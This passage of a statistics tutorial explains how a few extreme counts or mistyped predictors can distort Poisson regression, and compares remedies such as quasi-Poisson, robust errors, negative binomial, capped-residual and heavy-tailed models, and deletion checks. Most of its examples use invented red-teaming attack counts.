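A unit with high leverage does no harm if its count agrees with the model. Basu and colleagues simulated samples of 100 in which 5% or 10% of the predictor values were far from the rest but the counts still followed the model. A test that should give a false positive 5% of the time did so in 4.4% to 5.4% of samples. Such units can also help, because a wide range of predictor values makes a slope easier to estimate.

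An error in the predictor has a different effect from an extreme count. Pia and Vanhatalo (2026), in *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models*, study what happens as one unit's predictor value grows without limit while its count stays positive. Any nonzero slope then implies an expected count for that unit that is either almost zero or extremely large. Neither fits an ordinary positive count, so the estimated slope collapses to zero and its uncertainty keeps shrinking. They prove this for the negative binomial model too, and even for heavier-tailed models that can disregard an extreme count.

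A typing error can cause a similar problem. Suppose the five releases had 10, 8, 6, 5 and 4 successful attacks, again invented numbers. The estimated rate falls by 21% per release, a factor of 0.79 with an interval from 0.62 to 1.02. If someone enters the last release as number 50 instead of 5, the estimated fall shrinks to 1.3% per release, and the interval runs from 0.96 to 1.01. This interval is far narrower than the correct one and excludes the correct estimate of 0.79. Evaluators who use training compute or parameter counts as predictors face the same risk, because a unit error can change a value by a factor of a thousand.

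### Why the extreme count makes the estimate look more certain

In the red-teaming example, the log of the rate ratio has a standard error of

√(1/40 + 1/80) = 0.194

with the 64 and

√(1/40 + 1/16) = 0.296

without it. Adding the most erratic score in the data therefore reduces the apparent uncertainty by about a third.

This is because the formula uses only totals. More generally, the standard errors come from a matrix that combines the predictors with the fitted counts. The code in Breheny (2025), *Likelihood theory*, uses the residuals *y* − μ to update the coefficients, but it computes the information matrix, whose inverse gives the variances, from μ and the predictors alone. If the fitted mean for the new model is 8, the standard error is the same whether all ten people scored 8 or nine scored almost nothing and one scored 64.

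This would be correct if the Poisson assumptions held, because 80 independent successes give a more precise estimate of a rate than 16 do. But 64 successes by one person probably include many reuses of the same attack, and the regression counts each success as separate evidence.

Methods that estimate the scatter from the data, such as an ordinary *t*-test, react in the opposite way. The ten scores against the new model have a variance of 388, while the Poisson fit assumes 8. The *t*-test uses the observed variances and gives *t* = 0.6 for the difference in means, which is nowhere near significant.

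That protection is incomplete. In an example from *Statistically Significant Linear Regression Coefficients Solely Driven By Outliers In Finite-sample Inference* (2025), adding one outlier moved the slope of an ordinary linear regression from −0.05 to 1.62. The standard error rose by 60%, from 0.107 to 0.171, but the slope moved so far that it still became highly significant. A Poisson regression lacks even the partial warning of a larger standard error.

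In the five-release trend, the standard error of the slope likewise falls, from 0.170 with four releases to 0.096 with all five. Part of this drop is legitimate, because the fifth release extends the range of the predictor. The standard error would have been 0.127 if that release had an unremarkable count of 4. The rest of the drop, from 0.127 to 0.096, occurs because the final count is so high.

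Basu and colleagues measured how often a displaced estimate with a small standard error leads to a false finding. They simulated counts with a mean of about 2.7 and three predictors that had no effect on them. After they changed 5% of the counts to 15, the standard test was significant at the 5% level in roughly 45% of samples. In a harder simulation with ten predictors and samples of 100, they moved 5% of the counts 25 standard deviations from their means. The test then rejected a true hypothesis in 98.9% of samples, compared with 5.6% of clean samples.

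A count of 15 against a mean of 2.7 is much less extreme than the gap in the red-teaming example or the concentration of successes in the prompt-injection contest. Analysts who relied on plain Poisson standard errors could easily get false positives at these rates from red-teaming data.

### When the extreme count is real

Removing a unit shows how much a result depends on it, but not whether the result with or without it is right. In a much-analysed trial of the epilepsy drug progabide, one patient in the treated group had 151 seizures in the eight weeks before treatment began, about twice as many as anyone else in that group. *Bayesian Quantile Regression for Longitudinal Count Data* (2022) reports that the treated group averaged 31.65 seizures in those weeks with this patient and 27.67 without. The comparison group averaged 30.79, so including or excluding this patient changes which group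 appears to have started out worse. According to the same paper, there was no clinical ground for deleting the patient.

Outliers also affect the conclusions about seizures during the trial. When Basu and colleagues fit an ordinary Poisson regression, age has a significant effect, but there is no significant sign that the drug's effect depends on a patient's earlier seizure rate. Both findings reverse when they use a method that gives less weight to outlying counts. They call the second set of conclusions correct, but the data can't establish this because the true effects for these 59 patients are unknown, unlike those in their simulations.

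Discarding the extreme case is especially risky in red teaming. If the 64 is a logging error, the analyst should correct it. If it is real, one person has found a way to break the new model repeatedly, and others could copy it. A fit to the other nine people describes their results but leaves out what may be the model's most serious weakness. Fitting all ten gives the correct ratio of average successes, but that ratio doesn't show that most people found the new model harder to attack.

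## Which other models and error estimates help, and with what?

Most standard remedies for overdispersion change the uncertainty around a Poisson estimate but don't change the estimate itself. With three of the best-known remedies, the new model in the example of twenty invented red teamers still appears twice as easy to attack, but that estimate is much less certain. The ratio falls below 1 only with a method that limits how much one count can influence the fit.

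| Method (invented red-teamer data) | What it changes | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | (baseline) | 2.0 | 1.37 to 2.92 |
| Quasi-Poisson | Uncertainty | 2.0 | 0.27 to 14.9 |
| Robust standard errors | Uncertainty | 2.0 | 0.47 to 8.6 |
| Negative binomial | Uncertainty here, often the estimate too | 2.0 | 0.73 to 5.5 |
| Capped residuals | Both | 0.51 | 0.30 to 0.88 |

### Quasi-Poisson: one multiplier for every standard error

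A quasi-Poisson model estimates its coefficients with the same equations as a Poisson regression but lets the variance be φμ instead of μ. The usual estimate of φ is the dispersion statistic, which is the sum of the squared Pearson residuals divided by the residual degrees of freedom (the number of units minus the number of coefficients). Each Pearson residual is (*y* − μ)/√μ. The squares add up to 3.0 for the old model and 436.5 for the new one, so the statistic is 439.5/18 = 24.4.

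Every standard error then grows by a factor of √24.4, or about 4.9, so the standard error of the log rate ratio rises from 0.194 to 0.957. Because φ is estimated, the interval uses a *t* distribution with 18 degrees of freedom. This replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.10 and gives an interval of 0.27 to 14.9 for the rate ratio.

A single φ fits neither group well. The variance is 0.33 times the mean for the old model and 48.5 times the mean for the new one, and φ is the average of the two, 24.4. Two thirds of the variance that the quasi-Poisson model assigns to the log ratio therefore comes from the old model, whose ten scores hardly differ. The estimate of φ also depends on one person's score of 64. Without it, φ is 0.43, and the interval around the ratio of 0.44 becomes 0.30 to 0.67, which is narrower than the Poisson interval.

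### Robust standard errors: each unit's own residual

A robust standard error replaces the assumed variance of each unit with its squared residual. In a comparison of two groups with equal exposure, each group contributes its sum of squared residuals divided by the square of its total count:

√(12/40² + 3,492/80²) = √(0.0075 + 0.5456) = 0.744

Nearly all the uncertainty now comes from the new model, whose counts are more scattered. The interval is 0.47 to 8.6 with a multiplier of 1.96 and no correction for the small sample. A common correction enlarges each squared residual to account for the unit's leverage. With that correction and a multiplier of 2.10, the interval widens to 0.39 to 10.4.

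Quasi-Poisson and robust estimation usually agree more closely in large samples without such a lopsided group. *Basics*, a tutorial for the statistical software package topmodels, analyzes doctor visits by 4,406 Americans aged 66 and over. The dispersion statistic is 6.98. The standard error for the effect of each additional chronic illness is 0.004 under the Poisson model and 0.012 under both quasi-Poisson and robust estimation. All the predictors remain significant, but the *z* statistic for being male shrinks from −8.3 to −3.0.

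### Negative binomial: the same ratio, for a reason

The negative binomial model sets the variance at μ + αμ². Its equation for a coefficient divides each unit's residual by the extra factor in that variance:

Σ *x*(*y* − μ)/(1 + αμ) = 0

When two groups have equal exposure, everyone in a group has the same fitted mean and therefore the same denominator. The denominator cancels from the group's equation, leaving Σ(*y* − μ) = 0, as in a Poisson regression. The fitted means are again the sample means, 4 and 8, whatever the value of α. Switching to a negative binomial model because of the person with 64 successes therefore does not change the ratio.

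*Negative binomial regression and inference using a pre-trained transformer* (Svensson, 2025) gives the standard error for a comparison of two groups as √(1/*S*₀ + 1/*S*₁), where *S*₀ and *S*₁ are each group's sum of μ/(1 + αμ). For the red teamers, the maximum likelihood estimate of α, the value that makes the observed counts most probable, is 1.13. The sums are then 7.3 and 8.0, so the standard error is 0.51 and the interval runs from 0.73 to 5.5.

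This is the narrowest of the three remedies' intervals, and it is probably too narrow. With α = 1.13 and a mean of 8, the model implies a variance of about 80, while the ten scores have a variance of 388. Under the model, a person has about one chance in 1,100 of reaching 64 successes, yet the data it was fitted to include a person who did. If the analyst keeps the same data and model but chooses α so that the dispersion statistic, recalculated with the negative binomial variance, equals 1, then α is 2.9 and the interval is 0.42 to 9.4.

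Svensson found the negative binomial's dispersion parameter hard to fit accurately and simulated the consequences for very small experiments. Across 10,000 simulated problems with three units in each group, simple estimates from means and variances were as accurate as maximum likelihood. They also gave p-values closer to correct, while those from maximum likelihood were too large. The simulated counts came from a negative binomial distribution, so the simulations don't test how either method handles a count that is nearly impossible under the model.

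### When the negative binomial moves the estimate

With unequal exposure or a continuous predictor, units in the same comparison have different fitted means μ, so the negative binomial denominator, 1 + αμ, no longer cancels. A unit's weight in a Poisson fit is μ. Quasi-Poisson divides every weight by the same φ, which leaves the relative weights unchanged. In a negative binomial fit the weight is μ/(1 + αμ), which levels off at 1/α as μ grows, so units with large expected counts get much less relative weight than in a Poisson fit.

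In another invented example, one tester has 6 successes in one hour and another has 14 in nine hours. A Poisson regression estimates 2.0 successes per hour, which is the total successes divided by the total hours. A negative binomial model with α = 1 estimates 3.5, because it gives the one-hour tester nearly as much weight as the nine-hour tester. In the prompt-injection contest, where 50 people made most of the attempts, a negative binomial model with an offset for attempts would similarly shift weight from those 50 to the other 414.

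The same thing happens in the invented trend across five releases (10, 8, 6, 5 and 40 successful attacks). The last release has six times the weight of the first in the Poisson fit, but 1.3 times in a negative binomial fit (with α = 0.32, estimated by maximum likelihood). The estimated growth factor per release drops from 1.56 to 1.38, with an interval from 0.93 to 2.06. The trend is no longer significant, but the estimate is still upward even though the counts fell over the first four releases.

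The best-documented case of quasi-Poisson and negative binomial regression giving different results involves harbour seals. Ver Hoef and Boveng (2007), in *Quasi-Poisson vs. Negative Binomial Regression*, analysed aerial counts from 423 sites in southern Southeast Alaska. Survey crews cannot visit every site under ideal conditions, so Ver Hoef and Boveng used regression to adjust each count to the date, time of day and tide at which most seals would be ashore. The quasi-Poisson model estimated the population at 38,884 and the negative binomial model at 80,609.

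The gap came from the adjustment for date. At the start of the ten-day survey, the negative binomial model estimated 2.45 times as many seals ashore as on the average date, compared with 1.17 times for the quasi-Poisson model. With α at 0.77, a site with 10 expected seals had nearly the same weight as one with 100. The small sites therefore strongly influenced the date effect, which the model also applied to the large sites, where most of the seals were. When Ver Hoef and Boveng fitted the negative binomial model to the 226 larger sites alone, it estimated 34,239 seals at those sites. Fitting it to the 197 smaller sites alone gave 84,343, and adjusting to a date three days later gave 5,091, which makes no biological sense.

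They recommend plotting the average squared residual against the fitted mean, in bins. A straight line favours quasi-Poisson and an upward curve favours the negative binomial. Standard model-selection scores cannot be used to choose between the two, because they need a full probability distribution and quasi-Poisson specifies only a mean and a variance. They put more emphasis on the purpose of the analysis. They wanted to estimate a total, so they preferred quasi-Poisson, which gives large sites more weight. An evaluator estimating the total number of successful attacks has a similar reason to prefer it, while an evaluator who wants each red teamer to count roughly equally has a reason to prefer the negative binomial.

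### The case for keeping the Poisson estimate

Poisson regression gives consistent estimates even if the counts don't follow a Poisson distribution, as long as the model for the mean is right. Consistent means that the estimates converge on the true coefficients as the number of units grows. This holds because the estimates solve the equation Σ *x*(*y* − μ) = 0, and if μ is the true mean at each value of *x*, then *y* − μ averages zero, whatever its variance.

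*Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods* (Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux, 1984) established this for Poisson models with errors of unspecified distribution. A companion paper by Monfort and colleagues proved the necessary and sufficient condition for the general case. Economists now use the method for many outcomes besides counts. *Using generalized estimating equations to estimate nonlinear models with spatial data* (2018) notes that the outcome need not be a whole number, and cites the method's use for trade flows between countries.

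This supports keeping the Poisson coefficients and replacing the standard errors by default. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for analysts who care only about the mean. In a two-group comparison, the mean model cannot be wrong because each group gets its own mean. The negative binomial can be more precise if its variance formula is right, but the gain is uncertain in practice. *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* (2025) reports simulations with many zeros in which the Poisson estimator had smaller errors than a gamma-based estimator, even where the gamma-based one is the most efficient in theory.

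For a trend, the mean model can easily be wrong, and then Poisson and negative binomial regression converge on different answers. *Linear Model and Extensions* has a simulated example in which the Poisson slope is 0.12 and the negative binomial slope is −0.35. The negative binomial p-value is about 2 in a billion with the ordinary standard error and 0.15 with a robust one. A large gap between the two slopes therefore suggests that the fitted curve has the wrong shape, at least in a big sample. *Misspecified exponential regressions* (Santos Silva and Winkelmann, 2024) shows that when the shape is wrong, these estimators still find the best exponential approximation to the true mean, as measured by a weighted squared error. That approximation may not be very useful for five releases whose counts fell and then jumped.

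The negative binomial gives a usable prediction of the whole distribution, which the adjusted Poisson fits do not. Of the 4,406 people in the doctor-visit data, 683 made no visits. The Poisson model predicts 46 and the negative binomial predicts 618. An evaluator cannot work out the chance that a deployment has no incidents, or more than ten, from a correct mean alone.

### Few units, few clusters and very heavy tails

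Robust standard errors are reliable when there are many units and none dominates. The red-teamer data include few people, and one of them accounts for 90% of the squared residuals for the new model. The robust standard error is therefore about as sensitive to that person as the ratio is.

The problem is worse when the sample happens to miss the extreme person. Suppose that one red teamer in twenty can reach 64 successes against the new model and that everyone else scores like the other nine. The true average is 4.9. A group of ten has a 60% chance of containing no such person, and the robust interval for the average will then have an upper limit of about 2.5. A nominal 95% interval would therefore contain the true average about 40% of the time. No correction based on the residuals can fix this, because the missing person has no residual.

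Xu and Grunwald (2008), in *A simulation study comparing likelihood and non-likelihood approaches*, compared five methods on counts whose underlying rates followed gamma, lognormal or inverse Gaussian distributions. Three methods each assumed one of those distributions, and the other two were quasi-likelihood and robust standard errors. The choice of method hardly mattered when overdispersion was mild, but when it was strong, none of the five gave dependable false-positive rates, standard errors and power if its assumptions were wrong. They suggest choosing among the distributions by likelihood, but Valiquette and colleagues' simulations showed that such comparisons often pick the wrong family even with 250 counts.

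Small samples also need larger multipliers for their intervals. The trend across five releases has a dispersion statistic of 7.8 and three degrees of freedom, so the *t* multiplier is 3.18. The quasi-Poisson interval around the growth factor of 1.56 is 0.67 to 3.7. Aeberhard, Cantoni and Heritier adapt more refined tests to the negative binomial model in *Saddlepoint Tests for Accurate and Robust Inference on Overdispersed Count Data* and report accurate p-values in small samples. These tests improve the approximation, but they cannot provide information about a tail that the sample missed.

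Clustering reduces the effective sample further. If red teamers share attacks within teams, an analyst should add up the residuals within each team before squaring them, so that an attack copied by five people is not counted as five independent discoveries. Ten people in two teams then count as two independent units, too few for any formula to estimate the variation between teams reliably.

Unequal clusters provide less information than the same number of equal ones. The equivalent number of equal clusters is roughly one divided by the sum of the clusters' squared shares of the data. In the prompt-injection contest, 50 people accounted for 88% of the activity and 414 for the rest, so the 464 participants are equivalent to at most about 64 equally active ones.

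All of this assumes that the mean and variance exist. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a large count *k* falls in proportion to *k*^(−*a*). If *a* is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and if *a* is 1 or less, so is the mean. With *a* = 1.5, sample averages still converge, but an evaluator needs eight times the data, instead of the usual four, to halve the typical error, and intervals based on a normal distribution are wrong even in large samples. With *a* below 1, sample averages don't converge, and the ratio of two mean counts is undefined.

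The variance can't be infinite because there is a limit on how many attempts anyone can make, but counts far below that limit can behave as though it didn't exist.

### Capping the pull of a high count

Robust standard errors allow for a wrong variance, but despite their name they don't make the estimates resistant to outliers. A negative binomial model doesn't either. Amiguet, Marazzi and colleagues (2017), in *Robust estimators for generalized linear models with a dispersion parameter*, give the example of 32 hospital stays for nervous-system disorders. Three patients stayed 115, 198 and 374 days, which raises the mean from 4.4 days to 25.5. A negative binomial model with no predictors also estimates a mean of 25.5.

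Resistance to outliers requires a different equation for the coefficients. Cantoni and Ronchetti (2001), in *Robust Inference for Generalized Linear Models*, start from the Pearson residual *r* = (*y* − μ)/√μ. In a Poisson regression, a unit contributes *r*√μ*x* to the equation, which is *x*(*y* − μ) written another way. They make three changes:

- They cap *r* at a chosen constant *c*, so that a larger residual contributes *c* and no more.
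- They multiply by a weight that falls as the unit's leverage rises, such as √(1 − *h*).
- They subtract the average value that the capped contributions would have if the model were true. Poisson counts have a longer tail above the mean than below it, so capping alone would bias the estimate downwards.

With *c* = 1.345, a conventional setting, the fitted means for the twenty red teamers are 4.07 and 2.09, and the ratio is 0.51. The person with 64 successes is 61.9 above the fitted mean of 2.09 but affects it only as much as someone 1.9 above it would. A score of 5 or 6,400 would have the same effect. The ratio's interval, 0.30 to 0.88, is almost as narrow as an ordinary Poisson interval because it assumes that the counts are Poisson apart from a small share of contamination.

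Cantoni and Ronchetti tested their robust method on counts of marsupial species at 151 forest sites in Australia. They varied the count at one site from 0 to 6, all values that occur elsewhere in the data, and retested each time whether a habitat score predicts diversity. The p-value from the ordinary method ranged from 2.3% to 6.5%, so the count at a single site could determine whether the result was significant at the 5% level. The p-value from the robust method stayed between 2.6% and 3.3%.

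The cap protects against a few bad counts in an otherwise clean sample. Cantoni and Ronchetti acknowledge that their simple leverage weights fail when a large share of the data is bad. Amiguet and colleagues add that estimators of this general type become less resistant as the number of predictors grows. Their alternative first estimates the slopes from the ranking of the counts, which an extreme value barely changes. It then removes counts that are too improbable under the resulting model and refits the model to the rest by maximum likelihood, with an adjustment for the removal.

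Amiguet and colleagues applied the robust method to 649 hospital stays for hormonal and metabolic disorders, and it discarded 65 of them, mostly long ones. In ordinary negative binomial regression, the interaction between age and sex is significant but the effect of sex is not. The robust fit reverses both results. Amiguet and colleagues judge the robust model adequate for about 90% of the population, and any such method will likewise describe most of a population rather than all of it. Whether the remaining 10% can be set aside depends on the research question.

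### Mixtures with heavier tails

A second way to resist outliers is to keep every count and use a model in which extreme counts are unsurprising. Pia and Vanhatalo write a unit's expected count as λη, where λ depends on the predictors and η is a random multiplier. Fixing η at 1 gives the Poisson model, and a gamma distribution for η gives the negative binomial. Pia and Vanhatalo compare these with two much heavier-tailed distributions for η, the rescaled beta and the log-*t*, where the logarithm of η follows Student's *t* distribution.

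As a single count grows without limit, its influence on the coefficients fades to nothing under either of the heavier distributions, because a large η accounts for the count. Under the Poisson and negative binomial models, the influence does not fade. An earlier paper had proved that it fades under the rescaled beta, and Pia and Vanhatalo extend the proof to the log-*t*. Their proof relies on a very heavy tail, in which the density of η falls roughly as 1/(η(log η)^(1+*b*)), with *b* above zero, which is slower than any power law.

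In a log-*t* model, the multiplier on the rate has no finite mean, so neither does the count. An exponentiated coefficient still compares the λ of two groups, but λ is now the median of the underlying rate, since half of all multipliers fall below 1. A safety report that uses this model compares typical red teamers, and it should not call the result a ratio of average successes.

The theory covers infinitely large counts, so Pia and Vanhatalo ran simulations for smaller ones. They generated 10 or 100 ordinary Poisson counts, added one outlier at ten increasing distances from the trend, and measured how much the estimated coefficients changed. They also tried adding up to ten copies of the same outlier to 100 ordinary counts. They repeated everything 20 times.

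| Model | Count wrongly high or low | Predictor wrongly high or low |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Strongly affected | Strongly affected |
| Negative binomial | Copes with low counts, sensitive to high ones | Copes if the count is too low for its predictor, sensitive if it is too high |
| Rescaled beta | Resistant | Less sensitive than the two above |
| Log-*t* | Most resistant | Less sensitive than the first two |

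So the negative binomial is weakest on unexpectedly high counts, which is where a better model would help most with red-teaming data. The comparison puts it at a slight disadvantage, because these experiments fixed α at 2 instead of estimating it.

A model with a heavier tail is not always better. With 10 ordinary counts and an outlier, the rescaled beta model's 80% intervals contained the true coefficients most often. With 100 ordinary counts, it performed much worse, and the log-*t* did best, followed by the negative binomial. Pia and Vanhatalo suggest that such an extreme tail makes the estimates too variable when the outliers are only moderate. A version that applies the rescaled beta to some units and leaves the rest Poisson avoids the problem in their real data.

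### Extreme predictor values need separate treatment

The real data are 9,009 counts of polar bears in the Kara Sea, north of Siberia. Pia and Vanhatalo modelled them with sea-ice concentration, salinity and distance from the coast as predictors. Because of a satellite error, the data show no ice at one location where observers had counted three bears. Observers saw no bears at any other location with less than 28% ice. A count of three is unremarkable in itself, since the highest in the data is four.

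Without that location, the models predict about six times as many bears at the highest ice concentration as at the lowest. Including it, a single point in 9,009, lowers that to about four times as many. The log-*t* model did not prevent this, because the multiplier η can explain a count that is too high for its λ, but here the error was in the predictor.

Their remedy adds a second explanation for each unit. With probability 1 − θ the count follows the regression, and with probability θ it ignores the predictors and follows a baseline rate:

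*p*(*y*) = (1 − θ) · *f*(*y* | *x*β) + θ · *f*(*y* | 0)

If a predictor value is absurd, the second term can account for the count, so the slope need not collapse towards zero. Pia and Vanhatalo prove that this works for infinitely extreme predictors with any of the four distributions for η. The model that combines the second term with the log-*t* was the only one in their simulations to resist both kinds of outlier, and the faulty location in the polar bear data had no visible effect on it.

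The model also estimates the probability that each unit has a bad predictor, but this probability is a weak way to detect one. It averaged 0.42 for the faulty location, with an 80% interval from 0.002 to 0.99, and 0.09 for the other locations. An evaluator would do better to sort the predictor values and look for errors.

A zero count with an extreme predictor value has a subtler effect. It rules out every slope that would make counts rise toward that value, but the slope does not collapse, because a steep enough decline also predicts zero events. If someone records a release with no successful attacks as number 5,000, the model will show with near certainty that attacks are falling.

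### Models for too many zeros

Two other models deal with units that have no events. A hurdle model estimates whether a unit has any events, then estimates how many events occur in units with at least one. A zero-inflated model assumes that some units can never have an event and that the rest follow an ordinary count distribution, which can also produce zeros. Both models can change the estimate as well as its uncertainty, because they split one coefficient into an effect on whether events occur and an effect on how many occur.

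The hurdle model suits a contest in which most registrants solve nothing, if the evaluator wants to know separately who solves at least one challenge and how many those people solve. A zero-inflated model requires the stronger assumption that the zeros include both people who could not have succeeded and people who could have but happened not to. Logs of who attempted a challenge are better evidence for that division than a fitted probability.

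Neither model helps with the twenty red teamers, because only one of them had no successes. *Flexible model for varying levels of zeros and outliers in count data* (2025) shows that, in a data set with both excess zeros and outliers, a zero-inflated negative binomial regression fits most of the distribution adequately but misses the tail, where the outliers lie. The paper proposes a model that uses a discrete version of the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to describe the ordinary counts and the tail together.

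## How can an analyst tell whether a few cases drive a result?

An analyst can find out in a few minutes whether one or two units determine the result of a Poisson regression. The checks below start with a plot and end with repeated refits, and each can miss a problem that another would catch.

### Plotting the counts

A plot with one dot per unit exposes most extreme counts before any modelling. It helps to add the share of all events that came from the top one, three and five units. For the twenty invented red teamers, the shares are:

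| Invented data | Top one | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 15% | 40% | 60% |
| New model | 80% | 87.5% | 92.5% |

If ten people shared a Poisson mean of 8, the most successful would account for about 16% of the total on average, not 80%.

A large share may only reflect more testing. Someone who did 80% of the testing should have about 80% of the successes, so the analyst should plot rates as well as counts. Shares also don't account for a unit's position in a trend. In the invented series of five releases, the release with 40 successful attacks makes up 58% of the total wherever it falls, but its effect on the trend depends on its position.

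### Testing for overdispersion

The dispersion statistic for the red teamers is 24.4, but it would be about 1 if their counts followed a Poisson model. A chi-squared test of the squared residuals used to compute that statistic gives a p-value below 10^-80.

A widely used alternative, which Cameron and Trivedi published in 1990, gives a very different answer. Under a Poisson model, (*y* − μ)² and *y* both average μ, so the difference between them should average zero. The test computes

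((*y* − μ)² − *y*)/μ

for every unit and divides the average by its standard error. For the red teamers the average is 21.0 and the standard error is 19.1, so the test statistic is only 1.1. The person with 64 successes has a value of 384, while the other nineteen values lie between −1 and 8. That one value raises the average, but it raises the standard error almost as much. A second version of the test, which looks for a variance that grows with the square of the mean, gives 1.4. An analyst who relied on either version would keep the Poisson model.

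The statistic and the tests don't identify the source of the extra variation, but recomputing the statistic without the top unit helps. Here the statistic drops from 24.4 to 0.43, so nearly all the excess comes from one person. If the whole group were overdispersed, removing one of the twenty people would usually change the statistic much less.

A few cases can also drive a result when the dispersion statistic is low. In the earlier example of a typing error, entering release 5 as release 50 almost erases the decline, but the statistic is only 0.6.

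### Comparing observed and predicted counts

A rootogram compares the number of units that had each count with the number the model predicts. For example, the predicted number of units with a count of 3 is the sum of every unit's fitted probability of having exactly three events. The plot shows the square roots of both numbers so that rare counts remain visible.

The Poisson fit to the red teamers predicts about five people with three or fewer successes and about eight with seven or more. The actual numbers are twelve and one. The mismatch at the low end shows that the model also fits the ordinary red teamers badly. But a rootogram pools all the units, so a model that predicts too many events for one group and too few for another can still match the overall pattern.

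With randomized quantile residuals, the analyst can make the same comparison for each unit. For a count *y*, the analyst draws a random number between the fitted probability of fewer than *y* events and the fitted probability of *y* or fewer, then converts it to the standard normal value with that cumulative probability. If the model is right, the residuals look like draws from a standard normal distribution, even for small counts. For the new model, the person with 64 successes has a residual above 12, and the other nine have residuals below −1.7. These values change slightly with each random draw, so it is worth repeating the draw.

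### Measuring influence

Residuals alone can point to the wrong unit when leverage is high, as they do in the five-release trend. Cook's distance corrects for this by combining a unit's Pearson residual *r* with its leverage *h*. With *k* coefficients in the model, it is

*D* = *r*²*h* / (*k*(1 − *h*)²)

The fifth release has a Cook's distance of 35, compared with 3.6 for the first and 2.2 for the fourth. The release misplaced by the typing error has a distance of about 200, because its leverage is 0.996.

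Among the red teamers, the person with 64 successes has a Cook's distance (*D*) of 24, and nobody else exceeds 0.5. Analysts often investigate any value above 1. However, software that fits a quasi-Poisson model also divides *D* by the dispersion statistic, which the extreme count has inflated. That person's distance then falls to 0.99, just under the threshold.

Delabie and Goplerud (2025) point out in *Assessing Robustness of Post-Estimation Quantities of Interest* that Cook's distance measures a unit's influence on the whole model, while a researcher usually cares about one quantity. When the release with 40 attacks comes in the middle of the series, it hardly affects the trend, but its Cook's distance is still 8. The analyst should therefore also look at the change in the coefficient that the conclusion depends on.

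### Refitting without units and clusters

The most direct deletion check is to refit the regression, leaving out one unit each time. Removing the red teamer with 64 successes lowers the rate ratio to 0.44, while removing any one of the other nineteen leaves it between 1.89 and 2.22. Statistical packages often estimate these changes with a one-step formula instead of refitting. For the red teamer with 64 successes, the usual formula gives a ratio of 0.92, which would look like no difference between the models.

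Removing one unit at a time can miss a pair of extreme units, a problem called masking. Suppose a second person had 64 successes against the new model, in place of one of the scores of 2. The rate ratio is then 3.55. Removing either one of these two people still leaves it at 2.17, with a Poisson interval from 1.48 to 3.17, so the result appears to hold whichever one unit is removed. Removing both lowers it to 0.44, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.80. Twenty units form only 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a computer can check them all exactly.

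The analyst should then delete whole clusters, such as everyone on one team or every success that used one attack template. If the two people with 64 successes shared an attack, deleting every success that used it would expose the problem without a search through pairs. Because clusters overlap, the same data may need several rounds of deletion, each with a different grouping. In the prompt-injection contest, nine people contributed to one group of near-identical attacks, so removing any one of them could leave most of that group in place. Deletion by cluster can't reveal a shared cause that nobody logged.

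### Searching for the most influential few

Large data sets have too many subsets to remove each one and refit the model. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that checking every set of four points out of 400 would take over a billion refits, or more than 33 years at one second each. Their method, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, searches for the small set of points whose removal would change a conclusion most, and it finds a candidate set from a single fit.

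The method gives each unit a weight *w*, which is 1 if the unit stays and 0 if it goes. The Poisson equation from the earlier section becomes

Σ *w* *x*(*y* − μ) = 0

The derivative of the estimated coefficients with respect to unit *i*'s weight, taken with all weights at 1, is that unit's influence score:

ψᵢ = (Σ μ*xx*ᵀ)⁻¹ *x*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − μᵢ)

Here *x* is the list of a unit's predictors, including a 1 for the intercept. In a model with one predictor, the score for the slope simplifies to

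ψᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − μᵢ) / Σ μ(*x* − *x̄*)²

where *x̄* is again the average weighted by the fitted counts. To a first approximation, removing a set of units changes the slope by minus the sum of their scores. The analyst sorts the scores, takes the most extreme ones in the relevant direction up to a limit such as 1% of the data, and refits the model without those units. With a different target for the derivative, the same procedure can look for a loss of significance or for a significant result in the opposite direction.

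If refitting the model without the cases the search picked out reverses the conclusion, then dropping a set of that size can reverse it, even if the search was rough. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, search first and then refit when they check AI leaderboards. They note that the search can still miss fragile rankings.

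A precise estimate can still depend on a small share of the data. Standard errors shrink as the sample grows, but the effect of removing the worst 1% of points does not. Broderick and colleagues' figures for normally distributed influence scores imply that removing the worst 1% moves an estimate by about 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 points and about 8.4 with 100,000. An evaluator who treats hundreds of thousands of attack attempts as separate data points can therefore expect many small but highly significant differences to fail a 1% check.

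### Where the search fails

The red-teamer dataset is far too small for the approximation to be accurate. The person with 64 successes has an influence score of 56/80, or 0.70, so the approximation predicts that removing this person will lower the log of the rate ratio from 0.69 to about zero, which would mean almost no difference between the models. Refitting the regression without this person actually lowers it by 1.50, to −0.81, which means the new model's rate is less than half the old one's.

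The error arises because the effect of the weight isn't a straight line. With a weight of *w* on the 64, the new model's fitted mean is

(16 + 64*w*)/(9 + *w*)

The log of this mean changes at a rate of 0.70 when *w* is 1 and 3.9 when *w* is 0. As the weight falls, each further cut of the same size lowers the mean by a larger proportion. The approximation uses the rate at *w* = 1 throughout.

In simulations of linear regression, Broderick and colleagues found the approximation very good when they removed less than 2.5% of the data. One red teamer in twenty is 5%, which is above that range. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?*, extended the method to negative binomial models of gene activity. They advise using it with at least a hundred observations, and ideally a thousand or more. With fewer, they suggest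 that refitting the model exactly may be fast enough to use instead.

The search can also pick the wrong units, and then even the refit will look reassuring. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, simulated 1,000 points with a slope of about −1 and added a single point so far away that the fitted slope became almost +1. The method chose an ordinary point for removal. An influence score includes the residual as a factor, and the distant point had pulled the line so close to itself that its residual was almost zero, which gave it a low score.

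The same failure occurs in the Poisson trend with the typing error. Suppose the analyst looks for the release whose removal would make the decline steepest. The influence scores predict a change in the slope of −0.0011 from removing release 4 and −0.0009 from removing the mistyped release, so the analyst would choose release 4. Removing the mistyped release actually changes the slope by −0.22.

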